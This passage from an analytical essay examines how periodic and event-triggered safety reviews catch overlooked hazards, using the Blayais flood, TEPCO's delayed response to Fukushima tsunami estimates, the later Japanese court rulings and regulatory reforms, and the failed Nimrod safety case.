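With T = 10, R = 3, F = 3 and a triggered review of one year, the mean delay is 11 − 7*p* years. A trigger that works half the time cuts it from 11 years to 7.5, and one that works nine times in ten cuts it to 4.7. A trigger that works slightly more than one time in three shortens the mean delay as much as halving the interval between reviews would.

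This makes triggers look better than they are. The longest delay is still 16 years unless the trigger always works. Without scheduled reviews, findings that nobody picked up would go unaddressed until the plant closed or an accident exposed them. The value of *p* is also unlikely to be the same for every finding. An operator will readily admit the importance of a worn valve that costs little to replace, but will look much harder for reasons to doubt a study that implies a new sea wall. The problems left for scheduled reviews may therefore include many of the most expensive ones.

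A trigger also does not change F. It can bring forward the review of a problem and perhaps speed up the decision, but building the wall takes just as long.

### The flood at Blayais

Blayais has four reactors in marshland beside the Gironde estuary. *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais*, written by the French nuclear safety institute IPSN in early 2000, gives the history of the plant's dyke. Its designers had assumed a highest water level of 5.02 metres above the French reference sea level. The dyke stood at 5.2 metres along the estuary and 4.75 metres on the other sides. EDF's later studies, included in the 1998 edition of the plant's safety report, raised the highest water level to 5.46 metres, which was higher than the dyke. EDF planned to raise the dyke to 5.7 metres in 2000, then postponed the work until 2002. On 29 November 1999 the regional industry and environment directorate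 wrote to ask EDF for an explanation.

Four weeks later, on the evening of 27 December, a violent storm drove waves up the estuary and over the dyke. The tide was moderate, with a coefficient of 77, compared with 120 for the highest tides. Waves shifted the rocks protecting the dyke and wore down its top, and about 30 cm of water collected in one corner of the site. The water ran through handling holes and under buckled covers into an underground gallery, and from there into the buildings of units 1 and 2. Plant staff and firefighters later pumped out about 90,000 cubic metres.

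Both units lost the pumps that would have injected water into the reactor and sprayed the containment building after a break in the cooling circuit. Unit 1 also lost half of its pumps for essential cooling water. The emergency system that supplied its steam generators worked throughout. IPSN estimated that if this system had failed on the morning of 28 December, staff at unit 1 would have had more than ten hours to act before the core melted.

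More frequent reviews would not have helped with the low dyke. EDF had known about it since 1998 at the latest, four years before unit 1's second ten-year outage, and had already decided on the remedy. The delay was in F, not in T or R. EDF had postponed the work, but even the original date, 2000, would have been too late for this storm. EDF lacked adequate protection for the period before the building work. In January 2000 IPSN wanted it to install a reliable flood warning system, repair the dyke and block the water's routes into the buildings before the next very high tides, which were due later that month. If measures of this sort could be ready within weeks, EDF could probably have taken some of them in 1998.

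However, a 5.7-metre dyke might not have kept the site dry. According to Vial and Rebour (2007), in *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants*, the waves were an estimated 1.5 to 2 metres high, and nobody had originally considered such waves together with high water in the estuary. ASN's *Rapport d'instruction* attributes the flood largely to the waves. Afterwards EDF raised the whole dyke by a metre, twice the increase it had planned on the estuary side, and added a wall on top to stop waves. The planned increase was therefore both late and designed for the wrong flood, so building it sooner would have corrected only the delay.

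A trigger also failed on the night itself, when an alarm for high water in the estuary reached the control room of unit 4 at 10 p.m. and nobody passed it on to the other units, although the instructions required it. Unit 4 had lost both external power supplies earlier that evening and was relying on its diesel generators, and the operators apparently thought the procedure for that problem also covered the alarm. With the warning, staff would have shut unit 1 down sooner. The control-room procedure for high water also left out the step of activating the site's emergency plan, which the plan itself required. The plant activated the plan at nine the next morning, at the national regulator's request.

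### What the flood set off

The flood triggered a review of every French nuclear site. IPSN quickly sorted the 19 sites by ground level. Three had large margins, and eight stood above the design flood but needed checks on whether water could get in below ground. Six, including Blayais, stood below it and relied on other protection, and two lay beside canals whose water was higher than the site. In March 2000 the regulator told EDF to reassess the flood risk at all of them, according to a government answer published by the French National Assembly.

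A review of this kind could go well beyond the problem that started it. Under the existing rule, operators considered five sources of flooding: rivers, dam failures, tides, storm surges and tsunamis. Vial and Rebour list eight more that the reassessment added, including waves, heavy rain on the site itself, rising groundwater and burst pipes or tanks. When ASN (2019) set its conditions for unit 1 at Blayais, it cited the flood as the reason for considering additional situations.

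The review began within three months, but the repairs took years. EDF finished sealing the underground rooms at Blayais in 2006. The government expected the work at all sites to be finished by the end of 2007, but after the Fukushima accident ASN still listed unfinished protection at Cruas, Tricastin and Saint-Alban, and wave defences at Gravelines that EDF had yet to raise and strengthen. Meanwhile, the new dyke at Blayais was slowly settling and its wave wall had begun to tilt, which no single event would have revealed, and EDF had to raise and strengthen them in 2010.

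### Ten-year hazard reviews at the US Department of Energy

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns many nuclear facilities, most of them run by private contractors, and regulates them itself. Since January 1993 it has required operators to review their estimates of earthquake, flood, high wind and other natural hazards at least every ten years. By contrast, the NRC required power plant operators to look for vulnerabilities to external hazards once, in 1991, and did not order any corrections as a result.

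McDuffie and Hossain describe the procedure as it stood in 2013. An operator must check whether data, criteria or methods have changed enough to warrant a new estimate. It should look at the inputs as well as the likely result, because an estimate can lose its technical basis even if the final figure hardly changes. The operator then either recommends a new estimate to the local DOE office or records its reasons for not doing so and sends them there.

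When a new estimate is higher than the one in the facility's safety analysis, the operator works through these steps:

1. It checks whether the equipment and structures still meet current design criteria under the higher load.
2. If some may fail, it calculates how far they fall short and what their failure would do.
3. It proposes a plan with priorities for strengthening them, and justifies any weakness it intends to leave.
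4. DOE reviews the plan and decides whether to approve it.

The procedure firmly requires reviews but only weakly requires repairs. McDuffie, himself a DOE engineer, and Hossain acknowledge that the test of a "significant" change is "somewhat subjective" and that managers have more freedom over repairs than would probably suit nuclear power plants. DOE also pays for the upgrades, so it has a financial interest in the plans it approves. The paper gives no results from individual sites, so it doesn't show how often these reviews raised an estimate or led to stronger buildings. McDuffie and Hossain offered the procedure as a starting point for the NRC's Recommendation 2.2, which the NRC later replaced with an internal process.

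### Why most regimes use both

French operators reassess flood risk at periodic reviews and also after exceptional events such as the Blayais flood, according to ASN's *Complementary safety assessments*. ASN gives four reasons for revising flood levels since the plants were designed: new calculation rules, a broader range of data, better knowledge such as improved modelling, and the Blayais flood. These reasons suggest why operators need both kinds of review. The first three develop gradually, and on most days an operator can reasonably decide that little is new. But if the regulator had waited for the next scheduled reviews after the flood in December 1999, the other low-lying sites could have kept their old assumptions about waves for years.

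A fixed schedule removes the decision whether to look, which even better triggers cannot do. Under a trigger, someone has to argue that new information is important before anyone has studied it properly, and the people who know most about the plant may have reasons to disagree. Under a schedule, the operator has to study the information when the date arrives, and the regulator can require this without evidence of danger. Whether a change is significant remains a matter of judgement, as it does under the DOE rule, but the operator has to examine the evidence before making that judgement and record its reasons.

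## The tsunami estimates that Fukushima's operator did not act on

In 2008, consultants for Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the plant, where reactors 1 to 4 stood on ground 10 metres above sea level. TEPCO asked outside experts to study the question. In the meantime it kept its old design height and did nothing to protect the plant against a higher wave. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the buildings, and three reactors melted down.

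### From 3 metres to 15.7 metres

TEPCO put the pumps that drew in seawater for cooling on a strip of shore 4 metres above sea level. The emergency generators and their switchgear were in the main buildings, according to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Judgment concerning the case in which the court determined that the State* (2022). The plant therefore had two critical flood heights, or cliff edges. In *TEPCO and its governance*, a chapter of an independent report ten years after the accident, the journalist Toshihiro Okuyama puts the first at about 6 metres, above which the reactors would lose their means of removing heat. The second was at 10 metres, above which water could enter the buildings and cut off all electrical power.

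The original design tsunami height, set in 1966, was 3 metres (Omoto, 2016, *Learnings from Fukushima Dai-ichi Accident*). The designers took it from the highest water level recorded at a nearby port, after the Chilean earthquake of 1960.

In February 2002 a committee of the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a standard method for nuclear plants. The engineers choose the past tsunami that would have affected the site most and build a model of the earthquake that reproduces its watermarks. They then vary the model within reasonable limits and take the worst result. At Fukushima Daiichi this gave 5.7 metres. The method allows for errors about known earthquakes, but because it starts from past tsunamis, it gives little protection against an earthquake in a place where history records none. TEPCO's calculation assumed that no major tsunami earthquake would occur off Fukushima. (A tsunami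 earthquake is a shallow one that raises a much larger wave than its shaking would suggest.)

Five months later the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion challenged that assumption. Its committee of seismologists published a long-term assessment of the Japan Trench, where one plate of the Earth's crust slides under another. They concluded that an earthquake like the one that caused the great Sanriku tsunami of 1896 could happen anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. They put the chance of one somewhere along it at about 20% in 30 years. *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit* (Kaido, 2022), an account by a lawyer for shareholders who sued TEPCO's executives, gives the figure for the Fukushima stretch as 6%. In August 2002 officials at the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), asked TEPCO to calculate what such an earthquake would do at its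 plants. TEPCO objected, and the officials let the matter drop.

The question arose again in September 2006, when the government issued a new guideline on earthquake safety. Designers now had to consider any tsunami they could reasonably expect during a plant's life, even an extremely rare one. NISA told operators to check their existing plants against the guideline, an exercise known as the back-check. Around December 2007, TEPCO's civil engineers decided that they had to use the government's assessment. They commissioned a TEPCO affiliate to model the 1896 earthquake as if it had occurred at the trench off Fukushima, using the civil engineers' own method. The first result was about 10 metres, and varying the details of the earthquake raised the maximum to 15.7 metres.

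| Date | Basis of the estimate | Height at the plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Highest recorded water nearby | 3 m |
| 2002 | Civil engineers' method, with no major source off Fukushima | 5.7 m |
| Spring 2008 | The same method, with an 1896-type earthquake off Fukushima | Up to 15.7 m |
| Late 2008 | Model of the tsunami of 869 | About 9 m |
| 11 March 2011 | The actual tsunami | About 15.5 m |

The last figure is the greatest depth of water near the buildings, 5.5 metres, plus the height of the ground. It is close to the 2008 estimate, but the consultants expected the highest wave at the south-east of the site and water below 10 metres on the east side, whereas the real tsunami came over both sides.

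### The decision of July 2008

The civil engineers began planning a breakwater and a sea wall. On 31 July 2008 they met Sakae Muto, the deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. He decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the long-term assessment, and to keep the existing design height until the society reported. Its work was due to run until 2012. Makoto Takao, who managed the tsunami work, later testified that he had "lost heart". His subordinate Toshimichi Kaneto expected the study to conclude that a large tsunami was possible, because he knew of no technical evidence against the government's view. Their group manager, Toshiaki Sakai, thought Muto was buying time.

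Several of Muto's colleagues also doubted the figure. Kazuhiko Yamashita, deputy head of the department that managed the plants' equipment, told prosecutors that measures against a 15.7-metre wave had seemed unrealistic to him, but admitted that he had no particular scientific grounds for this. His superior, Masao Yoshida, who ran the plant during the accident, called himself almost an amateur on the subject. TEPCO also had a financial reason to hesitate. Its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, had been idle since an earthquake in 2007, and Sakai asked other operators how TEPCO would manage if the Fukushima reactors had to shut down too. The judges who heard the shareholders' case in 2022 could not rule out that Muto had put off the work for the company's sake, although they accepted that his decision had some rational basis.

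In September 2008 the engineers still called measures against a higher tsunami "indispensable" in a paper they gave to managers at the plant, according to Chiba's *Document shows TEPCO recognized risk of huge tsunami at Fukushima plant*. They wrote that it was hard to deny the government's findings completely, and they asked the managers to return the paper after the meeting.

In the summer of 2009 the same engineers proposed a joint group with the mechanical and electrical departments, because civil engineers could design a wall but did not know which rooms a flood would disable. The manager responsible for the earthquake resistance of equipment asked Sakai whether he really wanted to bring busy manufacturers a problem with no fixed water level. Sakai saw his point. TEPCO could not fix the level until the society reported, so the decision to wait for the study also delayed measures that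 did not depend on its result.

### The tsunami of 869 and what the regulator knew

Geologists were meanwhile finding sand that the tsunami of 869 had carried far inland in Miyagi and northern Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO received a draft paper by the seismologist Kenji Satake that modelled the earthquake behind that tsunami, and used the model to calculate waves of about 9 metres at the plant. Such waves would be lower than the ground around the buildings but 5 metres above the pumps, well past the first cliff edge. TEPCO therefore had an estimate above 5.7 metres that, unlike the 15.7-metre one, did not depend on the disputed 1896 type of earthquake.

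NISA knew of the 869 earthquake too. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked at one of its expert meetings why TEPCO had left it out of the back-check. NISA treated tsunamis as a subject for TEPCO's final report. That summer TEPCO told NISA about the estimates for 869 but did not mention the figure of 15.7 metres.

In early 2011 the government's earthquake headquarters was preparing a second edition of its assessment, which would cover the 869 tsunami. On 22 February Takao warned Muto by e-mail that NISA might issue instructions to operators once it appeared. On 3 March he and other power company engineers met the headquarters' officials, who had drafted a warning that huge tsunamis had struck the coast as far south as central Fukushima several times. TEPCO asked them to change wording that might suggest that earthquakes like the one in 869 had recurred. By 8 March the officials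 had added that there was too little data to tell whether they had. Okuyama calls this interference in a scientific document, while TEPCO maintains that it asked only for an accurate description. The added sentence may well have been accurate, but TEPCO had an interest in what it said and negotiated it in private.

On 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake, TEPCO showed NISA the 15.7-metre tsunami estimate, which it had received almost three years earlier.

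### Why Japan's periodic review did not force the question

Japanese operators already carried out periodic safety reviews, which the government had requested since 1992 and required at least every ten years since 2003. But the compulsory part covered only how the operator ran the plant and whether it had taken up new technical knowledge. Probabilistic safety assessment was voluntary, and no rule required reviewers to recalculate the worst flood. NISA's inspectors checked that operators had done the reviews but did not formally approve the results.

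A separate review of ageing was required after 30 years of operation and every ten years after that. On 7 February 2011, a month before the accident, NISA approved TEPCO's plan for managing the ageing of Unit 1, which was about to turn 40, during another ten years of operation. The plan concerned pipes, concrete and cables, so everyone involved could do this work properly without considering whether the sea might reach the building.

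The back-check covered tsunami risk but had no binding deadline. TEPCO left tsunamis out of its March 2008 interim report. The Japanese parliament's accident commission reported in 2012 that the company had postponed its final report from June 2009 to January 2016, with the regulator's tacit consent. The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a complete loss of power.

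The economy minister could already order a plant to comply with the technical standards, which from 2005 required protection against any tsunami that was "assumed to occur". But TEPCO argued that it was too early to assume a 15-metre wave, so the minister would first have had to decide whether the science justified assuming one.

The IAEA's 2015 report on the accident concluded that Japanese practice on periodic safety reviews and on re-evaluating hazards was not fully in line with international practice. It also found that TEPCO had not systematically reassessed the plant's vulnerability to external hazards during the plant's lifetime. If Japan had followed the IAEA's guide, TEPCO would have had to report its current flood estimate to the regulator and justify running the plant until it had dealt with any shortfall. TEPCO could still have answered that the estimate was under study, but NISA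 would probably have seen the figure well before March 2011 and would have had to accept or reject that answer.

TEPCO also gave the public a more reassuring estimate of risk than its own engineers were using. Between 2002 and 2004 it published estimates that serious containment damage at units 1 to 4 would occur between 1 and 1.5 times in 100 million years, counting only faults inside the plant. Internal estimates put a tsunami above 10 metres at between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years, at least several hundred times as frequent. Engineers commonly ignore events rarer than once in a million years.

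### The argument from expert disagreement

In the shareholders' case TEPCO denied that the 2008 figure had obliged it to act. Its defence runs as follows:

1. Experts disagreed about whether a large tsunami earthquake could happen off Fukushima.
2. The estimate of 15.7 metres was therefore not established.
3. It was therefore reasonable to have the question studied and to keep the existing design height in the meantime.

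The civil engineers' report included no source for such an earthquake off Fukushima, and some researchers thought the sea floor there differed too much from that farther north for the same kind of earthquake to occur. The headquarters rated its own confidence in the location and probability of these earthquakes as C on a scale from A to D. TEPCO also points out in its chronology that Fukushima Prefecture's tsunami estimate, which TEPCO checked in 2007 and 2008, did not exceed the company's own.

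Critics say the government's assessment and the civil engineers' method did not deserve equal weight. The assessment had gone through three stages of discussion among leading seismologists. The district court that heard the shareholders' case found in 2022 that the engineers had compiled their method without really considering whether there was a tsunami source off Fukushima. If that is right, TEPCO treated the engineers' silence on the question as disagreement with the government's assessment.

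The second premise depends on what "established" means. The estimate was not settled science, but it could still be probable enough to matter to an engineer. TEPCO's own people had studied that probability. They surveyed seismologists, tsunami researchers and TEPCO engineers, then weighted the rival views to estimate how often waves of each height would come. The frequencies of once in 10,000 to once in 100,000 years therefore already allowed for the disagreement. Doubt about the government's assessment had lowered the estimated risk, but not to a level that TEPCO could ignore.

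Even if the first two premises are true, the third does not follow. It is reasonable to study a disputed estimate before building a sea wall that would cost tens of billions of yen and might be the wrong height, but the study does not protect the plant in the meantime. On the most favourable of TEPCO's figures, a tsunami above 10 metres comes once in 100,000 years. If it causes losses of 13.3 trillion yen, the sum the district court later calculated, the average loss is 133 million yen a year. A neighbouring operator had fitted its buildings with watertight doors and barriers for 33 million yen. If the same work at Fukushima had cost ten times as much and prevented the loss half the time, it would have paid for itself in about five years.

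This calculation uses a loss figure that nobody had in 2008. It also assumes that any wave above 10 metres would have caused a similar accident, which one Supreme Court justice later doubted. Cutting the loss by a factor of ten would lengthen the five years to 50. TEPCO could still have compared the cheap measures with the risk, but it never seriously did. The IAEA noted that TEPCO had taken no additional measures while its evaluations continued.

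TEPCO's best defence is that operators receive many worrying estimates and can't act on all of them. Protecting against every disputed hazard would waste money and attention. But when a credible official body supports an estimate, the consequences would be catastrophic and some protection is cheap, the operator should install that protection first and argue about the rest later. Under this rule, the battery room gets a watertight door even while the size of the seawall is in dispute.

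The district court reasoned similarly in 2022. It accepted that Muto could reasonably send the question to the engineers' society, but faulted TEPCO for running the reactors for years with no protection against the wave in question. A sea wall would also have taken years to build, so the plant needed interim protection whichever side of the scientific argument was right.

### Tokai and Onagawa

Narabayashi (2016) notes in *Fukushima Nuclear Power Plant Accident and Thereafter* that the tsunami also struck the Tokai Daini and Onagawa plants, neither of which had a meltdown.

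The Tokai Daini nuclear plant, south of Fukushima, belongs to the Japan Atomic Power Company, in which TEPCO is a shareholder. In 2007 the local prefecture published a higher tsunami estimate, and the company raised the wall around the plant's seawater pumps from 4.9 to 6.1 metres. The 2011 tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there. Workers had not finished sealing one part of the pump area, so water got in and disabled one of the three emergency generators, but the other two kept the reactor cool.

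The company also built its protection in layers, fitting watertight doors and barriers to the reactor's buildings between December 2008 and September 2009 (the 33-million-yen work mentioned above). The sea did not reach those buildings in 2011, so the tsunami tested the pump wall but not the doors. The work took ten months, and TEPCO had more than two and a half years between Muto's decision and the tsunami. In the delay formula for reviews, F can be short for a small repair even when the main repair takes years.

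The Onagawa plant, north of Fukushima and closer to the earthquake, survived mainly because its owner, Tohoku Electric, had built it on high ground. The company's engineers first estimated a tsunami of about 3 metres, as TEPCO's had. Yanosuke Hirai, a former vice-president of the company, argued for a much higher site with the tsunami of 869 in mind, and the company chose an elevation of 14.8 metres. The earthquake lowered the site by about a metre, and the tsunami reached roughly 13 metres. Water still entered one building through a pump pit and disabled part of its cooling equipment.

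Tokai is a fairer comparison with Fukushima than Onagawa is, because Tokai's operator received a new estimate for an old plant and acted on it within the time available. Onagawa is of little use for judging periodic reviews, since its operator made the good decision before construction, and an existing plant can't be raised by five metres.

### Would countermeasures have worked?

In June 2022, the Supreme Court considered whether action would have prevented the accident, which is a separate question from whether TEPCO should have acted. Residents had argued that the State should have ordered TEPCO to protect the plant.

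Three of the four judges based their reasoning on normal engineering practice before 2011, which was to keep the sea off the site with high ground or a wall. They reasoned that if the minister had given the order, TEPCO would probably have built a wall to stop the estimated 15.7-metre tsunami, mostly on the south-east side. The real earthquake had a tsunami magnitude of 9.1, compared with 8.2 in the government's assessment, and released more than 20 times the energy. The judges concluded that even with this wall, a large amount of water would very likely have come over the east side.

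The argument is strong about the wall but weaker about other protective measures. Justice Kanno, who agreed with the majority, wrote that no expert had seriously called for other protection before the accident, and that nobody had regarded watertight rooms as a reliable defence. Yet TEPCO's engineers had listed more watertight buildings among measures to examine in papers for a February 2008 meeting with the company's president, and the owners of Tokai Daini had done such work. TEPCO conceded in its 2013 reform plan that waterproofing the battery rooms or preparing back-up power might have reduced the damage. In 2022 the district court's judges, who had visited the site, found that TEPCO could have finished waterproofing the main buildings and important rooms before the accident. Justice Miura, the one Supreme Court judge who dissented, took a similar view, according to Kaido.

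The majority asked what the operator would probably have done under an order, given the practice of the time, rather than what well-designed measures could have achieved. The first question suits a claim for damages, where the claimant must prove that the State's failure caused the harm. It is less useful for designing a safety regime, because past practice then becomes an excuse for not expecting better.

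Justice Kusano asked what would have happened if the smaller, predicted tsunami had come and TEPCO had done nothing. He went through the reactors one by one and found that most would probably have kept or quickly recovered power, because the earthquake would have left the outside supply intact and the water would have been shallower. Okuyama, by contrast, treats core damage as nearly certain once water passed 10 metres for any length of time. If Kusano was right, the 2008 estimate was a less direct warning of meltdown than it looks in hindsight, but it was still a warning that water could enter buildings that should always stay dry.

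### What the courts decided

Courts have given TEPCO's critics very different answers, partly because the critics asked different questions.

| Date | Court | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Tokyo District Court | Were three former executives guilty of professional negligence causing death and injury? | No |
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Must the State compensate residents for not ordering protection? | No, by three judges to one |
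| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Did former executives breach their duty to the company? | Yes; four of them owed it 13.3 trillion yen |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Should the 2019 acquittals stand? | Yes |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Should they become final? | Yes, for the two surviving defendants |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the 2022 award stand? | No |

The criminal case concerned, among others, 44 hospital patients who died during or after the evacuation. Prosecutors declined to bring charges, but a citizens' panel twice voted for them, and court-appointed lawyers then took the case to trial. In acquitting the executives, the judges doubted that the long-term assessment was reliable enough to require a shutdown of the reactors. Kaido objects that the judges never ruled on lesser measures. Sealing doors is a much less drastic response to disputed evidence than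 shutting down a large power station, so the acquittal does little to weaken the case for interim protection.

The Supreme Court decided the claim against the State on causation and did not settle whether the minister should have acted. Justice Kanno thought that both the government and TEPCO had been "excessively slow" in examining the assessment. Later judgments have followed the ruling. In January 2024 the Tokyo High Court, in the case Japan's Ministry of Justice lists as *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, also rejected a claim based on the 869 earthquake, finding that nobody could have foreseen that an earthquake of that size would send water above the level of the site. That is a fair reading, since the estimate was about 9 metres and the ground is at 10 metres, but it does not address the pumps at 4 metres.

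In the shareholders' case, the district court and the high court considered whether the executives had failed in their duty to the company, and disagreed about what the same assessment required of them. The district court found the assessment scientifically reliable and held that the executives had to act on it. Its award included 1.6 trillion yen for decommissioning and 4.6 trillion for decontamination and related work, and the rest was for compensation to victims.

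Nuclear Engineering International reports that the high court agreed TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but did not think it a sufficient basis for swift construction work. The judges held that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami. They also held that people who run nuclear plants have a public duty to prevent accidents using the latest knowledge, and that the executives bore a heavy social responsibility, according to a protest by Japan's Green party (緑の党グリーンズジャパン), *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025).

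It is odd for that judgment to require operators to use the latest knowledge but find that an official assessment created no duty to take even modest steps. One can defend the result on the narrower ground that directors should not owe trillions of yen for a judgment many of their peers would have shared. The shareholders said they would appeal, according to *Japan court rejects $92 bn damages verdict against Fukushima operator ex-bosses* (Hasegawa and Gardin, 2025). The Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on that appeal by October 2026.

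None of these cases decided whether TEPCO had to compensate residents. Japanese law makes a nuclear operator liable for accidents without proof of fault, and courts have repeatedly ordered TEPCO to pay. In January 2026 the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in more residents' suits, leaving in place judgments against the company and in favour of the State, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. The Sendai High Court ruled in another such suit on 16 October 2026, and Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that TEPCO must pay again.

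### The rules after 2011

Parliament rewrote the reactor law in 2012 and replaced NISA, which had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, with an independent Nuclear Regulation Authority. The most important change for old plants was that they must now meet current standards, usually after a transition period, and the authority can order a reactor to stop if it does not comply. After the Supreme Court's 2022 ruling, the authority's chairman, Toyoshi Fuketa, named this power among the lessons of the accident, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's association. The United States, by contrast, re-evaluated every site but left most of the resulting improvements voluntary.

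The duty has affected TEPCO's own Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. Unit 7 had until October 2025 to complete a back-up facility for severe accidents, but TEPCO did not expect to finish it before August 2029. Restarting the reactor would have meant shutting it down again within months, so in June 2025 TEPCO decided to start unit 6 first, where the deadline was September 2029. These dates come from *News Watch*, published by the anti-nuclear research group CNIC.

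New knowledge can set off the same process. In 2019 the authority found that a volcano in western Japan had once spread more ash than Kansai Electric's plants allowed for, and ordered the company to revise the plants' designs. It let the reactors keep running because it saw no sign of an imminent eruption. The authority published that decision, whereas in 2008 a TEPCO manager made the equivalent decision at an internal meeting.

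A tougher standard still depends on honest data. In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart the Hamaoka plant after a scandal over falsified data, according to J-CAST News' *浜岡原発のデータ不正に12億円の料金過大徴収 中部電力「不祥事まみれ」でも揺るがない経営、賃上げも続く* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Two top execs at scandal-hit nuclear plant operator resign* (2026) indicates that the falsified data concerned earthquakes.

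Operators must also assess the safety of their plants after each regular inspection and report to the authority, with a broader periodic review every ten years. The authority does not have to approve these reports before a plant continues operating, so the binding controls are the standards and the rules on plant age.

The 2012 law limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of up to 20. The 40-year figure had no precise technical basis, but the limit required a decision at a fixed date. Parliament loosened the limit in 2023. The economy ministry now decides on extensions, and time that a reactor spends offline for certain reasons, such as a safety review under the new standards, no longer counts toward the limit.

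In exchange, a new rule took effect in June 2025. An operator that wants to run a reactor beyond 30 years needs the Nuclear Regulation Authority to approve a long-term management plan covering ageing and the supply of obsolete parts. Each plan lasts ten years at most. If 12 years offline do not count toward the 60-year limit, a reactor could run until 72 years after it started, and its operator would need approval before years 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. These plans, like the one NISA approved for unit 1 in February 2011, mainly concern the condition of the plant. An operator would have to address a higher tsunami estimate under the duty to meet current standards, which did not exist when TEPCO received its estimate of 15.7 metres.

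## Whether the operator's safety argument is tested

A regulator may learn from an operator's review file that a safety argument exists, that the facility meets its rules, or that the argument has survived a serious attempt to refute it. Only the last gives much reason to believe the argument, and even a long file may not record such an attempt.

Suppose the operator of the coastal plant submits 900 pages in 2005. The pages show that the operator wrote a safety case and that the plant meets its licensing basis, but not whether anyone tested the four-metre flood estimate by looking for signs of higher floods.

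A safety case can grow longer without its argument being tested more thoroughly. Thompson and Taylor (2018), in *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*, complain that British offshore safety cases now run to 800 pages or more and are of little use to the crew. The number of regulations governing them rose from 17 to 41 between 1992 and 2015, and operators must include details of windows, lavatories and room temperatures in a document about fires and explosions. Thompson and Taylor believe that writing a safety case once meant challenging how a platform was designed and run, but that operators now write them to satisfy the regulator. They offer no measurements, but they were consultants, so their criticism went against their commercial interest.

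### Why operators argue their own case

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes, and to trust it more than evidence against. Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, describes it as a loop in which people believe something, act and experience the world as if it were true, and end up believing it more. An operator that thinks its plant is safe runs it on that basis, and each year without an accident seems to confirm the belief.

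The bias is probably stronger at a periodic review than at first licensing, because by then the operator has spent the money, its managers have publicly defended the plant, and the last review provides a template that already includes the conclusion.

Suppose one old plant in ten has a serious hidden flaw. Reviewers who mainly collect documents supporting the safety case pass 99% of the sound plants and 90% of the flawed ones. Out of 1,000 plants, they pass 891 sound and 90 flawed, so 9.2% of the plants that pass have a flaw, barely less than the 10% before the review. Reviewers who try to break the argument might pass 90% of the sound plants and only 20% of the flawed ones. They would then pass 810 sound and 20 flawed plants, so 2.4% of those that pass would have a flaw. The tougher review also holds up 90 sound plants instead of nine, which is a real drawback and one reason operators dislike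 it.

Regulators still leave the safety argument to the operator because its staff know things that no inspector could learn in a few visits, such as which valve sticks in cold weather. The operator also controls the budget and can change the plant. If the regulator wrote the argument, the operator could treat safety as the regulator's job. This can happen even where the law makes the operator responsible. The engineers who investigated the 2017 Oroville Dam failure concluded that its owner had relied too much on its regulators.

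### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, finished refuelling in the air over Helmand Province, Afghanistan. Within 90 seconds its crew had two warnings of fire or smoke. They could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic system to put it out. About six minutes after the first warning the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Defence Secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to find out why, and he reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

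Fuel had escaped and caught fire on a hot-air duct. Haddon-Cave (2013) puts the temperature of the pipes at 400 degrees in *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a speech to the oil industry. The danger had built up through modifications. The manufacturer fitted one duct in about 1969, its successor added another in about 1979, and permanent in-flight refuelling equipment followed in about 1989.

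From September 2002, military rules required a safety case for every type of aircraft. BAE Systems, the successor to the Nimrod's manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod safety case, and the Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. According to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*, the work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000.

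Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". One of these was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot ducts. At meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully and later rated H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

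All three organisations already assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years. According to Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, Haddon-Cave described the safety case exercise as archaeology because staff dug up old design documents to show that the aircraft was safe, and nobody had the task of looking for gaps.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a type of aircraft has flown *n* hours without a certain kind of fire, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* per hour, because that rate would leave a 5% chance of seeing no fire. For a fleet with 300,000 hours, the limit is one fire per 100,000 hours, which would mean losing an aircraft about every ten years if the fleet flies 10,000 hours a year. The record also covers only past use, and the RAF had been using its Nimrods much more heavily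 since the late 1990s, in theatres such as Kosovo and Iraq.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. This claim is unusually well supported for one made with hindsight, because the hazard, H73, was already on the list and only its analysis remained to be finished. In November 2004, while the safety case was still under way, a duct of the same kind burst on another Nimrod, and Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call.

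### Fifty years of reviews at Oroville

Oroville Dam in California, the tallest in the United States, has two spillways. The main spillway is a concrete chute that carries surplus water down the hillside. The emergency spillway beside it is a weir over which water would pour onto the natural slope if the lake rose too high.

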